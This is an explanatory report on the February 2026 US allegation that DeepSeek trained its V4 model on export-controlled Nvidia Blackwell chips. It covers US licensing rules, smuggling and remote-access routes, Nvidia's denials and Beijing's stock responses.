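# Responses to the allegation that DeepSeek trained an AI model on banned Nvidia Blackwell chips

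## The chips, the US export rules and the parties involved

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, China. On 23 February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwell chips, then the most advanced chips that the American company Nvidia sold. US policy was to keep those chips out of China. In *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, a story carried in India by the Deccan Herald, Reuters reported that this could breach US export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods or technology to certain countries or users.

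DeepSeek released the model in April 2026 as DeepSeek V4. The Chinese government, Nvidia, members of Congress and the US Commerce Department all commented on the February allegation or the wider problem behind it. Their statements are hard to judge without knowing which chips Nvidia could lawfully sell to China, on what terms, and how a Chinese company might get to use a chip that Nvidia could not lawfully sell there.

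### What it means to train a model on a chip

An AI model such as DeepSeek's is a very long list of numbers called weights. To train it, the developer feeds text through the model, measures how far off its predictions are, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Specialised chips (GPUs) do the arithmetic, usually thousands of them at once in a data center. Training a model on Blackwell chips means using them for this arithmetic.

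Training DeepSeek's earlier model V3 took 2,788,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $5.576 million at $2 an hour, according to a DeepSeek research paper that the policy analyst Gregory Allen cited in *Written Testimony* to the House science committee. A thousand chips running day and night would need about 116 days for that. But Allen pointed out that the figure covers only the final, successful run of the main training stage, and leaves out hundreds of earlier experiments and the later fine-tuning. A developer can use different chips for each of these, so it could truthfully say that it trained a model on one kind of chip even if it had used another for the experiments or fine-tuning.

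Newer chips matter because leading AI training runs use more computing power every year. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025) puts the growth at about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025), a study for the think tank Institute for Progress, lists speeds of 1,979 trillion operations a second for a chip from Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, and 5,000 trillion for a Blackwell GB200. Both figures are for calculations in FP8, a format that stores each number in 8 bits. Blackwell chips can also calculate in FP4, which uses 4 bits per number and is faster but less exact. Hopper chips can't calculate in FP4, but they can store a model's weights in it and calculate in FP8, so 4-bit weights alone don't prove that a Blackwell chip was used.

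Khan and colleagues estimate that Blackwell's advantage for training clusters is about 1.5 times after accounting for price, so a Chinese company with enough H200s, the best Hopper chips, could match an American training cluster for roughly 50 percent more money. As of December 2025, they had seen no evidence that any American lab used FP4 at scale. The quality of a DeepSeek model is therefore not enough to show that it was trained on Blackwell chips.

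### From the H800 to Blackwell

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how Nvidia has redesigned its chips for China several times to comply with US limits. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, restricted the H100. Nvidia then made the H800, a Hopper chip with slower connections to other chips. DeepSeek used the H800 for V3. BIS restricted the H800 about a year later, and Nvidia brought out the H20, which has much less raw computing power. BIS restricted the H20 in the spring of 2025, then approved its sale in August on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds.

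BIS compares chips by "total processing performance", which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A full-strength Hopper chip scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. *Chip Wars* (2025), by the bank MUFG, lists the same figure for the H200 and about 2,400 for the H20. By the same calculation, a GB200 scores 40,000.

In August 2025 President Trump suggested he might allow Nvidia to sell China a scaled-down Blackwell chip. The chip, which press reports called the B30A, would have had about half the performance of the top B300 at about half the price, so a buyer could make up the difference by ordering twice as many. Trump later changed his mind, saying the most advanced chips were for the United States alone, and in November the administration decided against the sale.

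| Chip | Generation | Total processing performance | Position for China on 23 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | Hopper | about 15,800 | Discontinued; under control since late 2023 |
| H20 | Hopper | about 2,400 | US sales approval since August 2025; Chinese authorities resisted imports |
| H200 | Hopper | about 15,800 | Case-by-case licences since 15 January 2026; no sales yet |
| B30A | Blackwell | about half of a B300 | Trump had refused it |
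| GB200 | Blackwell | about 40,000 | Presumption of denial |

### The H200 decision and the January 2026 rule

President Trump refused to allow Blackwell sales to China, but on 8 December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell the next best chip, the H200, to approved customers there, with 25 percent of the revenue going to the US government. Three experts discuss the decision in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*. One of them, Chris McGuire, objected that a data center with large numbers of older chips can train the most advanced models.

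The US government collects its share through a 25 percent import tariff, which the chips incur when they enter the United States for testing on their way from factories in Taiwan to China. Federal law forbids charging a fee in connection with an export licence, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) sets out arguments on both sides of whether an import tariff avoids either prohibition.

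The licensing terms themselves are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. Until then BIS had reviewed applications to send an H200 to China under a presumption of denial. The new rule promised a case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second, if the seller could certify a number of things:

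- The computing power of the product sent to China and Macau will come to no more than half of what US customers have received of the same product.
- The chips are not for military users or uses, nor for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, and no military user will get at them over a network.
- The Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and BIS gets a list of intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.
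- Exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- An independent laboratory in the United States tests samples from each shipment.
- A buyer that rents out computing power will not pass model weights trained on the chips to users whom the licence application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.

*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reported some researchers' estimate that these terms would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s. Tang and Tran doubted that anyone could audit the conditions once the chips were in China.

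Blackwell chips stayed under the presumption of denial. Lawyers describe that as effectively a bar, though BIS has said it can still consider and approve individual cases. So "banned" is fair shorthand for the position in February 2026, when the official who spoke to Reuters said "we're not shipping Blackwells to China".

US rules allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under licence, but it had sold very few by July 2026. On 10 February, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a hearing that Nvidia "must live with" the licence terms, according to Alper and Lawder, in *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China*; Nvidia had not yet agreed to the proposed conditions. Chinese customs authorities had told agents in January that the chips could not enter the country, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200*. A Chinese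 source quoted in the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* called the official wording "basically a ban for now". The day after the February allegation, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July the number was still "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips to China* (2026).

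It is therefore plausible that DeepSeek lawfully bought older H800s and some H20s inside China in time to train V4, but not that it lawfully bought Blackwells there.

### What counts as a violation

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers the export of a controlled item from the United States, its reexport from one foreign country to another, and its transfer within a country. It applies to foreigners as well as Americans. A chip made in a Taiwanese factory and bought by a Malaysian data center can still need a US licence before anyone sends it on to China. Training a model is not in itself an export.

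Using a chip that reached the user unlawfully can also violate US export rules. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using Ascend chips from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, would break the rules, because BIS judged that Huawei had broken them in developing the chips. By the same reasoning, a company that knowingly used smuggled Blackwells would violate the rules.

The Congressional Research Service notes that a "knowledge" standard limits companies' responsibility for how their exports are eventually used. So although a Blackwell chip in a Chinese data center would be strong evidence that somebody broke the law, it would be quite weak evidence that Nvidia did.

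### Four routes to a chip

A **licensed sale** is the simplest route. It was available for the H200, under the conditions above, but in practice not for Blackwell chips in China.

**Smuggling** means getting the chip into China without the licence. It often works by diversion, in which a buyer in a country where the sale is legal takes delivery and the chips then go to someone who could not have bought them. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips to China. The first report about DeepSeek and Blackwell chips, published the same month, also described diversion. Data centers abroad installed the chips, then others dismantled them and shipped them to China, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025).

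In a **purchase by a foreign subsidiary**, a Chinese group's company in, say, Singapore buys the chips and keeps them outside China. The January rule appears to cover this, because it keeps the presumption of denial for any buyer whose parent company is headquartered in China, wherever the buyer is. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that US officials worried a few months later that Chinese firms had obtained Blackwells this way, and that new guidance followed.

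With **remote access**, the chip stays where it is, and the Chinese company rents time over a network on hardware that someone else owns. "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it," the investor Stephen Wu told the news agency AFP, in The Straits Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI*. He gave the example of a customer in Shenzhen who logs in to a data center in Malaysia. His description omits that BIS can attach conditions about remote users to an export licence, as it did for the H200, but there was no general ban on remote access. The Biden administration had proposed limits on Chinese use of foreign data centers in January 2025, and the Trump administration withdrew them that May. In February 2026, the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud computing, had passed the House but was not yet law. Tang and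 Tran called remote access a "path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips.

"Trained on Blackwell" fits three of these four routes, which differ greatly in law. There may have been no violation if DeepSeek rented Blackwells in Malaysia, but there almost certainly was one if it ran smuggled chips in China. The official did not explain how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, but said they were probably in a DeepSeek data center in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The allegation's legal significance depends mostly on that detail, which would rule out renting abroad. It needs its own evidence, because proof that Blackwell chips had trained the model would not show where they were or who owned them.

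### DeepSeek, Nvidia and the voices of Beijing

DeepSeek became widely known in early 2025, when its models rivalled some of the best American ones and unsettled stock markets. It has repeatedly said that access to computing power is its biggest constraint. Some American officials and companies also accuse it of distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. The official who made the chip allegation to Reuters also made this one, saying DeepSeek had probably used models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A company can distill a rival's model on legal chips, so denying one allegation does not answer the other.

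Nvidia has a commercial interest in the outcome. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that selling advanced chips to China reduces the incentive for companies like Huawei to catch up, and David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, took the same view. Critics in Congress from both parties think the chips would strengthen China's military. Nvidia also gave DeepSeek technical help with a model that ran on H800s, according to a letter from John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, described in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026).

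Three Chinese government bodies make the statements relevant here. The embassy in Washington answers requests from American reporters, and the Foreign Ministry in Beijing, which oversees the embassy, takes questions at regular press briefings. The Ministry of Commerce handles trade and can also take action, as it did in September 2025 when it opened an antidumping investigation into American analog chips. Other agencies act on chips too. The market regulator, for example, found Nvidia in breach of antitrust terms that same month. All of these bodies speak for the state, while DeepSeek is a private company. When the embassy criticises US export controls in general, it does not say whether DeepSeek had the chips.

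## December 2025 and January 2026: the first smuggling report and Nvidia's denial

On 10 December 2025, two days after President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, the technology news site The Information published *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model*. Six unnamed people with knowledge of the matter told the site that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwell chips, which smugglers had brought into China. A US official made the February allegation almost eleven weeks later.

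### The scheme that the sources described

The six people described a form of diversion that used real data centers as cover. Tom's Hardware, in *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*, and The Decoder, in *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*, give more of the detail:

1. A shell company buys Nvidia servers for a data center in Southeast Asia, where the sale is legal, and installs them properly.
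2. Contractors working for the server manufacturers visit the site to confirm that the machines are in place and that the buyer is complying with export rules.
3. Once the inspectors have left, smugglers take the servers apart and get the pieces through customs under false pretences, reportedly carrying some in suitcases.
4. Dealers put the servers back together in China.

The smugglers reportedly preferred eight-chip servers, such as Nvidia's HGX B200, to the GB200 NVL72, which holds 72 chips and is much harder to move. Three thousand chips would fill 375 of the smaller servers. Tom's Hardware puts DeepSeek's earlier training cluster at 2,048 H800s, so even 3,000 Blackwells would have had more than three times that cluster's computing power.

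Accounts differ on who carried out the inspection. The Decoder says Nvidia or its partners installed and tested the chips, while Bloomberg mentions only companies that develop server equipment. This affects how much Nvidia could have known firsthand.

All of this coverage relies on the same six people, so it doesn't corroborate their account. A paper DeepSeek published on 2 December provides some circumstantial support. In it, the company said that it trailed the best American models partly because it had used less computing power in pre-training, the main training stage, and that it planned to use more. That shows a motive for getting better chips, but DeepSeek could have meant chips of any kind.

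The Decoder also says that Blackwell chips were reportedly essential to the new model because they have hardware that speeds up sparse attention. This technique saves computation by having a model use only selected parts of the preceding text. "Essential" is probably too strong, since Khan and colleagues estimate that enough Hopper chips could do the same work at a higher cost.

The sources also said DeepSeek had been buying Nvidia chips through indirect channels for two years, according to Asia Business Daily's *Brought in Through Indirect Channels as Individual Components*. Blackwell chips had not been on sale for that long, so the claim must cover older chips too.

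DeepSeek did not immediately respond when Bloomberg asked about the report, Bergen wrote in *China's DeepSeek uses banned Nvidia chips for AI model*. DigiTimes, a Taiwanese technology publication, also reported no response.

### What Nvidia denied

Nvidia replied the same day. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware, "We haven't seen any substantiation or received tips of 'phantom datacenters'", meaning sites built to deceive Nvidia and its manufacturing partners, then dismantled and rebuilt elsewhere. The spokesperson said such smuggling "seems far-fetched", but that Nvidia pursues any tip it receives.

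Nvidia's reply addressed only what the company had seen or heard of one method of smuggling. The spokesperson did not mention DeepSeek or Blackwell. The reply could be entirely true even if DeepSeek had thousands of Blackwells, because the chips might have arrived in some other way, or in this way without Nvidia finding out.

Several outlets nonetheless presented Nvidia's statement as a denial that DeepSeek was using the chips. CNBC titled its article *Nvidia refutes report that China's DeepSeek is using its banned Blackwell AI* (2025), but Nvidia had neither denied the use nor offered the proof that "refutes" implies. Stocktwits' *Nvidia Denies Claims Of DeepSeek Using Banned Blackwell AI Chips* also reported a denial of use, and telecomlive's *Nvidia says China's DeepSeek is not using its Blackwell chips* attributed to Nvidia a statement its spokesperson had not made. Gizmodo's headline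 more accurately described Nvidia as calling the reports of an elaborate smuggling operation far-fetched.

Nvidia had been more direct six months earlier. In June 2025, a State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100 chips and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade export controls. An Nvidia spokesman replied, "Our review indicates that DeepSeek used lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100" (NDTV, *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*). Three other people told Reuters that DeepSeek did have H100s, though far fewer than the 50,000 that a rival's chief executive had claimed, so Nvidia's denial may have been wrong.

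Nvidia's wording in December may have been vaguer because it knew much less about a model that DeepSeek had not yet released. It had worked with DeepSeek on the H800 in 2024, so it had good reason to think it knew how DeepSeek had trained its older models. The vaguer wording should therefore not be read as a hidden admission, but it left open whether DeepSeek had trained the new model on banned Blackwell chips. In February, Nvidia declined to comment on the official's allegation, according to a Reuters story carried by ARY News.

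### How far-fetched was it?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had made a much broader statement on 17 May 2025, telling Bloomberg in Taipei, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). He argued that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, so nobody could slip one into a backpack, and that Nvidia's customers watch themselves carefully because they want to keep buying.

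The first reason applies to the 72-chip system, but it is weak when smugglers choose eight-chip servers and take them apart. The second reason depends on the customer being honest, because a shell company set up for a single purchase has no long relationship with Nvidia to protect.

Evidence of diversion was also public when Huang spoke. Singapore had charged three men with fraud in February 2025, in a case that local media linked to the movement of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. On 8 December, two days before Nvidia called the phantom data centers far-fetched, the Department of Justice announced in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* that a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty to smuggling. This was the $160 million case involving H100s and H200s, which ran from October 2024 to May 2025, the month of Huang's statement. Prosecutors also allege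 that workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company, "SANDKYAN", and that the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts.

So diversion was real, and Huang's statement was wrong, whatever he knew. But the Texas case doesn't show that anyone had built a data center to fool inspectors, which is the part Nvidia doubted in December. Senators later quoted Huang's statement in a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website.

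An indictment that New York prosecutors unsealed in March 2026 comes closer. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) sets out the charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, a manager in its Taiwan office and a contractor. Prosecutors say the three sold servers to a company in Southeast Asia, which passed them on to buyers in China in unmarked boxes. The servers contained H100s, H200s and Blackwell B200s. The intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers from 2024 onward. More than $510 million of them went on to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, just before Huang's statement.

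The defendants and their associates are accused of filling warehouses with dummy servers so that auditors would think the real ones were still there, a cruder deception than a phantom data center. They also allegedly produced false leases to suggest that the intermediary had enough data center space for everything it was buying. Before a Commerce Department check in December 2025, the contractor and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the dummies. Nvidia issued its reply that same month.

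These are allegations, and Supermicro, which prosecutors did not charge, says the defendants deceived it too. Prosecutors filed the indictment after Nvidia's denial, so Nvidia could not have taken it into account. If the charges are true, people were deceiving inspectors in Southeast Asia about far more than several thousand chips. Even $510 million would buy 10,000 chips at $50,000 each, a high estimate that includes the rest of the server. This makes the story about DeepSeek more plausible, but it is not evidence that DeepSeek received any of these servers.

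### Software that can locate a chip

Nvidia was meanwhile building software that could show which country a chip was in, which could have helped to answer the question. Reuters described the software on the day of The Information's report, in a story that The Standard ran as *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. The software measures the delay when a chip exchanges messages with servers that Nvidia runs. Since no signal travels faster than light, a short delay means that the chip must be fairly near the server. Repeating the measurement with servers in different places narrows down the location. Nvidia planned to offer the feature first on Blackwell chips, which have better security features for proving that a chip is genuine.

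The software's weakness is that customers choose whether to install it. In its post about the software, Nvidia described it as an opt-in service for monitoring things such as power use, temperature and errors, and did not mention smuggling. Nvidia also said that its chips have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. It had reason to stress this, because China's cybersecurity regulator had already questioned it about backdoors after American politicians called for location checks, and a feature that pleased Congress could reduce Nvidia's sales in China.

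A smuggler would not install the software. It might still help if Nvidia or the US government required every large buyer abroad to run it, because a data center whose servers all stopped reporting soon after an inspection would look suspicious. Nvidia did not require this. It released the service in 2026 as Fleet Intelligence, which customers still install themselves. In the launch post, Nvidia listed inventory, health checks and proof that a chip is genuine and unaltered, but did not mention checking which country the chip is in.

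Nvidia had no general way of knowing where its chips were after delivery. It depended on inspections, tips and its customers' honesty, so its December reply that it had "seen no substantiation" is only weak evidence that no smuggling had happened.

### Moolenaar's letter of 28 January 2026

The next challenge to Nvidia concerned older chips. On 28 January 2026 Moolenaar wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about records that the House committee on China had obtained from Nvidia (House Select Committee on China, 2026). The letter does not mention Blackwell chips or The Information's report, but it repeats the committee's April 2025 claim that DeepSeek runs on advanced Nvidia chips that the US restricts.

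Nellis (2026) reported in *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* that the records date from 2024 and show Nvidia staff helping DeepSeek train more efficiently through what Nvidia called an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". Nvidia noted internally how few GPU-hours V3 had needed. It also proposed packaging DeepSeek's model as a ready-made product for its own business customers.

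DeepSeek had already published the number of GPU-hours, but the records also showed Nvidia's part in achieving it. They fit Nvidia's statement in June that DeepSeek had used H800s. Moolenaar did not accuse Nvidia of breaking the law by helping DeepSeek. He conceded that DeepSeek had looked like an ordinary civilian company at the time, and that Nvidia had given it "standard technical support". He complained that this help had let DeepSeek get nearly the best results from chips that were supposed to hold it back.

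Moolenaar also claimed that China's military later used DeepSeek's models. He cited an October 2025 report by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, based on Chinese military procurement records. According to the letter, military hospitals and mobilisation planning units had reportedly begun using the models, and the armed forces were testing them for command and intelligence work.

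DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so a military hospital can download a model without the company's help. Military use alone does not show that DeepSeek works for the military. The State Department official had claimed in June that DeepSeek's support went beyond making its models available, and that procurement records for the military and its suppliers mentioned the company more than 150 times, but Reuters could not verify those records.

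From this history Moolenaar drew a conclusion about the H200. If Nvidia had been unable to tell that DeepSeek's work would reach the military, he argued, no seller could honestly give the assurance about military users that the January rule requires. He asked Commerce for three things:

- guidance on the H200 rule that would reliably prevent the military from gaining the kind of access it had gained through DeepSeek
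- a proposed rule on the risks of using Chinese AI models in the United States
- a briefing by 13 February on both, and on how Commerce would enforce the H200 conditions

He accepted that strict enforcement might stop H200 exports to China altogether. The first request is hard to meet because Commerce can forbid a buyer to let soldiers use its chips, but once a company has published a model, the military can run it on any suitable hardware. Preventing that would require restricting what Chinese buyers may publish, or not selling them the chips.

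Nvidia answered that China "has more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications", and that it would make no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology. Huang had similarly said in July 2025 that the military "simply can't rely on" American chips because the US could cut off the supply, according to The Nightly's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang brushes off US fears*. Nvidia's spokesperson added that the administration's critics were "unintentionally promoting the interests of foreign competitors", according to Channels TV's *Nvidia AI Tech 'Powering China's Military'*.

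None of this disputes the records. 3DTested's *Nvidia says Chinese military dependence on American tech would be 'nonsensical'* notes that Nvidia did not directly address the claim that it had given DeepSeek technical help. The argument about dependence also does not answer Moolenaar's point, because an army can do without American chips and still benefit from a model that a civilian company trained on them.

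DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters, which had asked outside business hours in China, and the Commerce Department did not immediately respond. A later version of the story, The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, included a response from the Chinese embassy's spokesperson, Liu Pengyu, who said that China opposed overstretching the concept of national security and politicising trade and technology. Liu did not mention DeepSeek's chips or its links to the military.

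## 23 and 24 February 2026: the allegation and the first answers

On Monday 23 February 2026, less than four weeks after Moolenaar's letter, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips. The first version of the story, Steve Holland and Alexandra Alper's *DeepSeek Used Nvidia's Blackwell Chips to Train AI Models Says US Official* (2026), did not name the official or describe any supporting evidence. By the next morning, Reuters had expanded the story without changing the official's claims. The longer version, carried by the news site Citizen Digital, mostly added background and comments from former officials.

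### What the official alleged

The official made four claims, and was surer of some than of others:

- DeepSeek trained its latest model on Blackwell chips. Reuters reported this without a "probably".
- The chips are probably in a cluster, meaning a large group of linked chips, at DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia.
- The US government believes that DeepSeek will remove technical indicators that might reveal its use of American AI chips.
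- The model probably relied on distillation of American models, including those of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

The claim about training is the firmest, but Reuters did not give the number of chips, the dates or the stage of training. The claim could therefore be true whether DeepSeek had used Blackwells for the whole main run or only for fine-tuning. The figure of several thousand chips comes from The Information's sources in December, and nothing in the Reuters story shows that the official endorsed it. Reuters also wrote that the model could come out as soon as the following week, but it is unclear whether that estimate came from the official. DeepSeek did not release V4 until April, but the delay is therefore weak evidence of how good the official's information was.

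The official said the chips were likely in Inner Mongolia, but did not confirm it. Whether anyone broke US law depends mostly on where the chips were, and Reuters wrote only that the training "could represent" a violation.

Reuters did not explain what the technical indicators were. A company that publishes a model usually releases the weights, the code and settings for running them, and a paper on how it trained the model, any of which can contain hints about the hardware. The official was apparently talking about American chips in general, although DeepSeek had openly described training V3 on H800s. DeepSeek might have wanted to hide its use of American chips for reasons unrelated to US law. Chinese authorities were pushing companies to use domestic technology, according to ICT Business' *China Rejects Claims It Was Spying on Nvidia*, so a new model that depended on Nvidia could have been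 awkward for DeepSeek in China.

This prediction made the allegation harder to disprove, because if the published model had contained no trace of Blackwell chips, the official could have said that DeepSeek had removed the traces. Finding some would support the claim about training but also mean that DeepSeek had not removed them all. That is roughly what happened in November, when Will DePue reported in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* that he had found a match with Blackwell hardware in V4-Flash's weights.

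The distillation claim is separate from the chip claim. OpenAI and Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek of distillation, and Reuters did not say whether the official had independent evidence of it.

### What the official would not say

The official declined to say how the US government had got its information. It could have come from intelligence agencies, a company, a criminal investigation or even the people who had spoken to The Information. Governments have good reasons to protect their sources, so the refusal isn't a sign that the evidence was weak. But it left outsiders unable to tell whether the allegation independently supported the December report or repeated it. The specific location in the allegation is a small sign that the information was separate.

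In its expanded story, Reuters called the official's account a "confirmation" by the US government. That word seems too strong, because the account came from one unnamed official who offered no evidence, and the department in charge of export controls had not responded. MEXC's *U.S. officials target DeepSeek for training new AI model* (2026), an article reposted on a cryptocurrency exchange's site, was more careful and discussed what might follow if the US confirmed the claim.

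The official also declined to say how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, and so did not endorse The Information's account of phantom data centers. If the chips were in Inner Mongolia and the US was not "shipping Blackwells to China", somebody had probably moved them there unlawfully. The official did not say who, when, or through which country, details Nvidia would have needed to check the claim against its own sales.

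Reuters also asked how the news would affect the administration's decision on whether DeepSeek could buy H200s, and the official would not comment. DeepSeek therefore still had a possible H200 licence to lose. Under the January rule, a licence depends partly on assurances about who will use the chips and for what. It would be odd for the government to accept such assurances from a company it believed was already using banned chips, but the official did not rule it out.

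### The embassy's four objections

The Chinese embassy in Washington did answer Reuters. Its statement, which the Deccan Herald also carried, lists four objections to US policy. Chinese officials had been raising most of them for years.

"Drawing ideological lines" means treating countries differently because of their political systems. The phrase has been used in AI policy since at least October 2023, when China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) opposed both ideological lines and "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries from developing AI. When the Biden administration announced new AI export controls in January 2025, ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun complained that the US was splitting the world into tiers, with access for countries that were "close" and none for "the rest", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s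 Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025* (2025). Applied to Blackwells, the objection is roughly that the US would sell China the chips if China were an ally.

"Overstretching the concept of national security" means calling ordinary business a security risk to block it. Chinese officials use the phrase in all sorts of disputes. Guo used it on 6 February 2025, after South Korean government departments had blocked access to DeepSeek, according to Xinhua's *Spokesperson* (2025). The embassy's Liu Pengyu used it in January 2026 when responding about Nvidia's technical help to DeepSeek, according to The Standard. In April, Ambassador Xie Feng asked how anyone could classify Chinese garlic as a national security threat, according to CGTN (2026). AI chips are a much harder case than garlic because the same chips can serve a chatbot company or an army. The embassy did not say what limits on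 them it would consider reasonable.

The embassy's complaint about the "expansive use of export controls" comes closest to addressing the allegation, because it concerns the kind of rule that DeepSeek might have broken. The embassy was objecting that the US restricts too many products and buyers, but it did not thereby deny that DeepSeek had broken a rule. Guo had made the same objection more harshly in January 2025, when he accused the US of "abusing export controls to maliciously suppress China".

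"Politicizing economic, trade, and technological issues" means letting political aims settle matters that Beijing thinks should be left to markets. Xie made the same point in his April speech, when he called for more decisions based on market rules and commercial logic. Beijing is accusing the US of citing security when its real aim is to hold China back.

Three of these four objections had been a standard answer to questions about AI for at least a year. On 10 February 2025 the state newspaper China Daily asked Guo about DeepSeek's success. He said that China supported innovation by its companies, and objected to drawing ideological lines, overstretching the concept of national security and politicising trade and technology (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on February 10, 2025*, 2025). The English version of this answer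 in Global Times' *China opposes drawing ideological lines, says FM* (2025) is even closer to the embassy's statement.

Two days later the news agency AFP asked Guo about a speech in which US Vice President JD Vance had said that authoritarian regimes were using AI to control their citizens. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2025* (2025) shows that Guo repeated the three objections word for word. Neither question was about chips. A year later, the embassy's statement used the same formula and added the phrase about export controls.

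None of Beijing's four objections addresses whether DeepSeek had Blackwells, and Beijing could make all four whether or not it did. One could take the word "politicizing" as a hint that the official had invented the story, but the embassy didn't say that, and an allegation can be true even if it is politically convenient.

MEXC's article nevertheless told readers that the embassy "rejected the accusation". It then quoted the embassy's statement, which contains no rejection of it.

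When Chinese officials want to reject an accusation, they usually do so in plain words. In June 2025, after a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military, a Defense Ministry spokesman objected to "slander and smear", as Jiang (2025) reported in *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use*. The Chinese embassy later called claims that Chinese entities were stealing American AI technology "groundless", according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*.

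The lack of a denial in February is not an admission. Diplomats in Washington may well not have known what chips DeepSeek had, and a denial could have embarrassed them if evidence had turned up later. Their standard reply was a safe response to a story that had just come out.

### The Foreign Ministry is "not familiar"

The next day, a Reuters reporter at the Foreign Ministry's regular briefing in Beijing summarised the official's claims and asked whether they were accurate. The reporter also asked whether Chinese firms could use Blackwell chips without violating the export controls (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 24, 2026*, 2026).

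"I'm not familiar with what you mentioned," the spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied. She added that China had repeatedly made clear its "principled position" on US chip exports to China.

The first part of this is hard to take literally, because the ministry's own embassy had already commented on the story and the reporter had just summarised it. Mao may not have been briefed, but the ministry also uses the phrase to avoid questions. In February 2025 Bloomberg asked Guo about a report that Beijing was drawing up a list of American technology companies to target with antitrust investigations. He too said he was not familiar with it, then made the usual objections about national security and politicised trade.

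The phrase can also come with a denial. In January 2025 a reporter asked Guo about suspicions that China was behind unidentified drones over Germany. He said he was not familiar with the matter, but added that China firmly opposed "groundless speculations and false accusations". Mao added no such denial about DeepSeek's chips. Later in the briefing, AFP asked about Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had illegally extracted capabilities from its Claude chatbot. Mao said only that she was not familiar with that either.

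When the reporter asked about lawful routes, Mao could have said, without discussing DeepSeek, that US rules did not generally forbid Chinese companies to rent Blackwells in other countries. She may not have known the rules well enough, or she may have seen no advantage in drawing attention to remote access when the House of Representatives had just passed a bill to restrict it. Her silence on this point is not evidence that DeepSeek lacked a lawful route.

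It is also unclear how the "principled position" would apply to a Chinese company with banned chips. Beijing criticised US limits on chip sales, but in January Chinese customs had told agents not to let the H200 in, even though the US had agreed to allow its sale. China also uses export controls itself, so its objection is to how the US uses them. On the day of the briefing, its Ministry of Commerce had put 20 Japanese entities on an export control list and 20 more on a watch list. Mao defended this as lawful and necessary for national security a few minutes before she took the question about DeepSeek.

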